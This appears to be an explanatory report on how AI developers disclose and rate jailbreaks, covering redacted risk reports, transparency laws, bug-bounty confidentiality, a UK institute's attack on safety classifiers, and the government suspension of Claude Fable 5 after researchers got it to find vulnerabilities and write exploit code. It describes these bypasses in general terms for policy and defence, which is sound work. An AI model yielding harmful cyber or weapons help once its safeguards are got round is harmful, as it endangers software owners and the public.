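Anthropic blacked out some text in a related report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It said that publishing some of this text would directly increase the risk of misuse, and that the rest was commercially sensitive and revealing it would not have brought a "commensurate public benefit". Technical employees and an internal team that looks for faults in the company's safety arguments could read the full report, and Anthropic planned to show the blacked-out text to some outside reviewers.

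For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the blacked-out text to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and asked both METR and the internal team whether the redactions were appropriate. That is the most useful question to ask a reviewer, because only someone who has read a passage can tell whether it contains a security secret or an embarrassment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR saw for a previous review of an Anthropic report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. The updated review concerned AI that automates research, and an equally thorough outside review of misuse safeguards would need people who know weapons or cyberattacks.

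Readers of a redacted report can see where a passage is missing, roughly how long it is and what surrounds it, so they can ask about it. OpenAI's summary tells readers that a longer report exists, but they can't tell whether the summary leaves out two more pages on thresholds or an unsolved problem. A summary is easier to read, though, and avoids the risk that the text around a redaction will reveal what was removed.

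Anthropic's reports include some bad news despite their redactions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls some of what the report revealed alarming but credits the company with publishing things it didn't have to. He adds that this credit assumes Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

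### What the law asks for

Several recent laws require developers of the largest AI models to publish some information about their safeguards against risks on the scale of mass casualties or worse. The laws mostly let each company decide how much detail to give.

| Rule | What the developer publishes | What it may leave out | Who can read the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Summaries of its safety framework and of its report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would undermine the safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office receives the full documents |
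| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk | What it must hide to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Nobody automatically; the company keeps the full text for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it (June 2025) | A safety and security protocol | Similar grounds, including trade secrets | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request |

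The EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and must show compliance with the Act by other means. Under the code, the public summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the safeguards. California's law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing. These developers' frameworks must explain how they apply protections against catastrophic risks and how they use outsiders to test them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

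None of these rules requires a company to publish a threshold, a classifier's training data or its weights. A developer could comply with a general description of its filters, which is much less than Anthropic and OpenAI already disclose. The rules differ mainly in whether officials see the full text. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives it even if no one suspects a problem, and must keep it confidential. In California, the attorney general might have to open an investigation first, and would need some reason to think that a redacted passage mattered.

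California requires a company to describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Of the three rules in the table, only this one obviously addresses the difference between commercial and security secrets, and it does so weakly. Both are lawful grounds for removing information, so a company has no legal need to present a commercial secret as a security secret. It may still prefer to, because "this would help terrorists" sounds better than "this would help our competitors". Many items are both kinds of secret. A classifier's architecture, for example, is useful to a rival and, to a smaller extent, to an attacker, so the company can truthfully cite security while caring mostly about competition.

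SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. This rules out some of the strategies in the game-theory models, such as announcing that a retrained classifier works after a test has shown that it doesn't, though in many cases a company can still legally say nothing about the test.

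Outsiders can sometimes test a developer's claim that information must stay secret for security by checking whether other developers publish it. Anthropic published the formula that combines its two classifiers and the number of serious flaws its paid attackers found, and OpenAI published Luna's weakest subject. A competitor that withholds equivalent information as too dangerous to release would have to explain why its safeguards are more fragile. This test works only for information that at least one company has released, and no large developer has yet published the thresholds of the classifiers that guard its best models.

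## Who is told when a safeguard fails

A system card describes a safeguard as its developer understood it on release day. Anyone who later finds a way past it, or hears about one, has to decide whom to tell.

Software companies have faced this decision for decades, and their usual answer is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company, and both sides accept an embargo, typically of a few months. While the company works on a repair, the finder says nothing in public but may warn others whose products share the flaw. The finder publishes when the embargo ends. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a coordinating centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the US, has taken in such reports, arranged repairs among the affected companies and published advisories once the repairs were out. The deadline stops a company from leaving a report unaddressed, as Anderson's vendor did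 for nine months.

Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw keeps it private until the developer repairs it, fits jailbreaks badly because it depends on a repair that makes publication safe. If a weakness can't be fully repaired, the finder must either publish something attackers can still use or stay silent for good. A jailbreak report can also serve as an attack, since the text that demonstrates the flaw may work for anyone who pastes it, sometimes on other companies' models too. Finders may also have broken the developer's rules by looking for the flaw, because usage policies forbid trying to get harmful answers.

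Jailbreaks are easier to handle in one respect. When a repair does exist, it reaches every user at once, so a short embargo may be enough.

### Bug bounties and their confidentiality terms

Under a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its first Constitutional Classifiers, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Davies and colleagues, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions within seven days, but only one had a fully universal method.

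Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that applicants have to be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings to a company that grades them by criteria the applicants can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher whose jailbreak works on both companies' models can't be sure of being allowed to tell one company after reporting it to the other.

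Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a company needs time before details are published. They would keep harmful answers and complete prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. But they quote the companies' own terms, and an agreement that still binds a researcher after the repair protects the company's reputation more than the public.

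Researchers outside these programmes have fewer options. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give users no way to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model would help build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, because acknowledging a report creates a record that a victim could later use in court.

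Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic pays nothing for it. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of political pressure, and they want one like it for biology. But the risks also differ, because a software owner can usually fix a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, while protecting people from a pathogen takes much longer.

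### Telling rival developers

Confidentiality does the most harm when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum has set up a mechanism for its members to share information about such threats. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was one of the two models for which FAR.AI's testers found many universal jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the weakest advanced models people can access, so a warning shared only with the Forum's members may not reach the company that most needs it.

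Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. It would publish how often people find jailbreaks and how long each developer takes, on average, to repair them. Repair speed is one of the two speeds that deter attackers in Majumdar and Chavan's model. Because the clearing house would hold a large stock of working jailbreaks, it would be an attractive target for thieves.

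In July 2026, researchers from several US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Developers still choose whether to respond to the reports.

### Publishing a weakness that no patch removes

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had to decide whether to publish its automated attack on commercial classifiers. Delaying publication would not have made the attack safe to disclose. The institute informed Anthropic and OpenAI at least six weeks before publication, and both companies reproduced the attack with its help and began working on countermeasures. The institute then published the general idea and the results, but withheld the code, the attack texts and some of the details that made the method efficient and stable.

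Davies and colleagues give three reasons for publishing:

1. The weakness comes from the way such classifiers work, so defenders well beyond the two companies, including those who use classifiers for other purposes, should know about it.
2. The central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar.
3. The finding points to a practical improvement, monitoring across many requests, and they think spreading awareness of this outweighs the small extra risk of informing attackers.

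In Swire's terms, they claim that disclosure would help attackers little and defenders a lot. The claim about attackers also matters for the length of the embargo. If attackers discover such a method on their own at a rate of 0.1 a month, their chance of doing so within six weeks is about 13 percent, and at 0.5 a month it is about 50 percent. So if attackers were close, a longer silence would have left other defenders unprepared while keeping little from those attackers.

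The institute also tested how much its paper would help attackers, which few researchers do before publishing. It watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public version of the paper, and concluded that the engineers would need substantial further research and development. That fits the several weeks a company researcher needed even with the UK AI Security Institute's help. But a delay of weeks or months is only a minor obstacle for a well-funded group, and it will shrink as AI models get better at writing and debugging code.

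The institute could decide this itself because it hadn't signed away the right to publish. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. An independent researcher who submitted the same finding under the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote would have needed Anthropic's consent to publish it, even in outline.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

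Four months later, a much smaller finding caused far more disruption. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

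At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. It barred foreign nationals in the US or abroad from using both models, with no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived (Willison, 2026, *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*).

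The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 didn't explain the government's concern. The same day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had read a report it believed to be the basis of the order. In coordinated disclosure, the company that has to fix a flaw gets the details first, but Anthropic had to work out which flaw the government meant after being ordered to suspend access.

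The government justified the order on national security grounds. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. These statements show why a serious jailbreak would worry officials, but they are not evidence that this one was serious.

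Other motives may have mattered. The Defense Department had already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Willison quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the company might settle the matter by changing its attitude. Anonymous sources in a political quarrel are weak evidence, but the order's lack of detail makes such explanations harder to rule out.

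Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. It said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that no leading developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to have it recalled.

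That first statement didn't mention that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June, along with tests in which eight other models did the same. The omission shows why outsiders should be careful with either side's summary of a report they can't read.

The best-informed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report to assess, and she said it wasn't paying her. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted on purpose. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and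 the model "working as intended". She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also described the jailbreak as minor at most, but acknowledged having little information about the specifics.

Later events partly support Moussouris. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99 percent of the time but interrupts more harmless coding, even though the technique, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's tests is accurate, the government's testers also thought well of the original safeguards, even though the government had treated those safeguards as a reason to withdraw the model.

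On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first because the government knew who its users were, an example of tiered access rather than secrecy.

Moussouris and *The Atlantic* had described the technique publicly by 16 June, two weeks before the new classifier was in use. With ordinary software, that would have exposed every customer, but this model was switched off, so nobody could try the technique on it. Withdrawing a hosted model temporarily stops every jailbreak, but it also takes the model away from every honest user, a group Anthropic put in the hundreds of millions.

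The case may also discourage people from reporting narrow jailbreaks, if they think a report could shut down a product they or their employers depend on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Techzine suggested that the order had frightened OpenAI into releasing its GPT-5.6 models in stages.

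Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It will also show officials its misuse reports before publishing them. The government will therefore hear about some failures before customers do, and will need a way to judge which ones are serious.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic drafted a scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that they modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Each jailbreak gets a score on four factors, and the total places it on one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one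 below.

The table applies the four factors to the Amazon technique, using the public accounts of it.

| Factor | What it measures | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Zero, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the same technique works on | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
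| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Middling, since the request was simple but manual steps followed |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Low if only trusted people knew it, and full marks once the press had described it |

The technique rates CJS-0 because its capability gain is zero, regardless of the other factors. If the government had evidence that Fable 5 found something the other models couldn't, the capability gain would be above zero and the other factors would count. The scale thus turns a political argument into a question that testers can answer by giving other models the same code.

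The first factor changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way is reasonable as a measure of added risk, but one company's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks on other companies' models. Once its model gives out an ability freely, a jailbreak that gets the same ability from a better-guarded model scores zero.

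### When silence lowers the score

The rating accounts for secrecy through its discoverability score. A technique gets full marks if it is already public or anyone could easily find it, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

An attack that takes months of specialist work is out of reach for anyone who hasn't done that work, but a finder's discretion protects a safeguard only until somebody else has the same idea or the report leaks. The finder can't know whether an attacker has already had the idea. The Amazon report reached the government, Anthropic and at least one outside expert, and the press had its main point within four days of the order. Any score that assumed the report would stay confidential would have been out of date before Anthropic had finished its repair.

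The rule also gives a developer a small reason to prefer reporters who stay silent, since their silence makes its jailbreaks look less severe. Discoverability is more useful for deciding what to repair first than for telling a regulator how bad a weakness is. If ten reports arrive on the same day, the jailbreak already circulating online is the most urgent to fix, but the regulator needs to know what happens when a secret one gets out.

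Anthropic reduces the problem by letting its staff set a rating above the total score but never below it. They may raise it if, for instance, the jailbreak has no near-term repair, combines with other open findings, or has produced one exceptionally dangerous result. The scale covers only cybersecurity, whereas the UK institute's attack was on safeguards against biological misuse. Under the same rules, though, that attack would have scored zero for discoverability before publication, because it took months to develop and the institute kept it confidential. Staff could still have raised its rating because it had no complete repair.

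An older score makes no allowance for secrecy. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a formula for scoring jailbreaks out of 10:

10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of companies, models and forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and the last is the quality of the resulting answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80 percent quality, scores 6.95. The score doesn't depend on how many people know the technique. The formula doesn't measure whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, so an embarrassing but harmless jailbreak could score highly.

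### From Anthropic's draft to the Forum's

By early November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, also limited to cybersecurity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that Anthropic had shaped the new version. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the four factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

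Each factor now gets a score from zero to three. Capability gain and scope together measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood are added to give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how high or low the rating can go. A zero means the developer should handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies and security ratings, and the Forum stresses that it doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

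The Forum appears to have changed how secrecy affects a technique's score. Tom's Hardware describes a scale for ease of discovery on which a technique scores zero if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and three if anyone can look it up. On that description, the score depends on what an attacker would need, so a simple trick wouldn't count as hard to find just because its reporter kept it quiet. This is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than Anthropic's draft is, although a technique's score still rises when somebody posts it online.

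The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend this kind of shared rating to other catastrophic risks. Companies still grade biological and chemical jailbreaks by their own criteria, in the programmes with the strictest confidentiality terms.
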